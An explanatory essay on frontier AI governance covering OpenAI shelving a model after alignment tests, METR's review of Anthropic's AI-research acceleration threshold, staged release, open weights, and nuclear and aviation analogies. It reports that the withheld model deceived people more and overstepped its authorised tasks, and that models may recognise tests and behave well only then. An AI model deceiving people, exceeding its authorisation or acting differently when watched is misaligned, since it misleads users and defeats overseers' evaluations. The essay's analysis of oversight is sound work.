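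This approach resembles the early rules on recombinant DNA, which combined sealed laboratories with bacteria that survived poorly outside them. Alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers intend, is the counterpart of the weakened bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so for now it depends mostly on containment and monitoring.

### The model OpenAI held back

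OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

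A developer can therefore decide not to release its own product, even when it is competing with rivals and no official has ordered it to hold back. The company lost fairly little by doing so, some weeks and the money spent on training, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision would be much harder for a company that had nothing else to sell or whose rival had just released something better.

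Outsiders would need the pass mark and both sets of results to judge whether the later model passed the test that the earlier one failed. Without these, they could not tell whether the company had improved the model, lowered the standard, or done some of both.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since faster progress could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings three times the computation and methods three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would bring two years' gain in one, or 81-fold. Anthropic revised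 this threshold in April and again in July, saying it had proved difficult to define.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

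Five days later, in a securities filing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR's estimate does not settle whether that distinction is fair, because the estimate covers well-specified tasks and the threshold covers general ability.

The published assessment leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because if faster progress is the danger, publishing information that speeds it up would add to the risk. But the deletions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed. An official with access to the full text would not have this problem.

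Anthropic need not stop when a model crosses the threshold, but it must obtain an outside review of any risk report on such models from which it has removed important evidence. The reviewer sees nearly everything, may publish disagreements and must comment on whether the deletions were reasonable. Anthropic still selects the reviewer, but the trust must approve the choice, and organisations that depend entirely on AI companies for their income are excluded. This is better than the system in Gujarat, where factories hired and dismissed their own auditors.

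### Does staged release work for AI?

Staged release works only if harm appears early and on a small scale, and if someone is able and willing to stop the next stage. AI models meet these conditions unevenly.

Some faults show up in tests, as the break-in at Hugging Face proved. But Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to recognise a test and behave well during it. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the faults of such a model.

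There is also little time to judge risk between releases. METR's review of the August report appeared in November, and OpenAI released two major models between September and November. A developer can shorten the review delay by giving reviewers access during training, but a harm that builds up over a year of use will still appear only after the release of several newer models.

A developer can usually stop a model that runs on its own servers, but it is less certain to tell anyone when there is reason to stop it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of AI misbehaviour.

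### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, copy it and train away its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor, repair or recall those copies, so detecting a fault after publication is of little use.

Publishing a model also has benefits. Independent researchers can study it closely, a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and no government can cut off everyone's access overnight, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. For a model with modest abilities, these benefits may well outweigh the risk.

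A developer can keep some of the advantages of staging by offering the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later. The decision to publish needs different evidence because filters on the developer's servers don't protect published weights. Testers should therefore remove the model's safeguards, retrain it as a skilled attacker would and measure what it can then do. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them, so the frameworks treat security as a safeguard.

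Forkast, a trade news site, reported in August that the White House's framework exempts models with open weights from federal security review. If so, the review leaves out the very releases that a company cannot reverse.

### Nuclear power and aviation as models

Many proposals for AI borrow from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Those on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic, and recommend that developers show in advance that risks are below a set limit, that regulators have real technical expertise, and that companies report accidents and near misses.

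Critics of the comparison with nuclear technology argue that software is easy to copy and hard to detect, that it changes much faster than reactors, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz notes that released model weights have no direct nuclear parallel, but argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it may show which policies would fail. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy nuclear rules.

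A deeper objection is that any safety case depends on a list of hazards, and that list may be incomplete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that when a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often it occurs. With frontier AI, many possible disasters have never happened, and no one has thought of them. Analysts cannot assign a probability to an event missing from their list, and they tend to fill the list with things that have happened before.

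Carpenter and colleagues suggest a partial remedy borrowed from insurance. American insurers already have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. For AI, one team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost, updating the estimates as knowledge improved. This would identify some dangers that nobody had imagined, though their odds would still be unknown. The estimates would be guesses at first, and nobody could tell how many disasters the writers had failed to imagine.

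The objection is strong against borrowing numerical failure rates from other industries but much weaker against borrowing their safety practices. Engineers can give an aircraft part a failure rate because they know how it fails and can test thousands of copies, whereas a figure of one in a billion for an AI catastrophe would have almost no evidence behind it. But a developer doesn't need to know the probability of an accident to name a risk owner, keep a hazard log, or explain an odd result before going on, which the operators of Fermi 1 failed to do.
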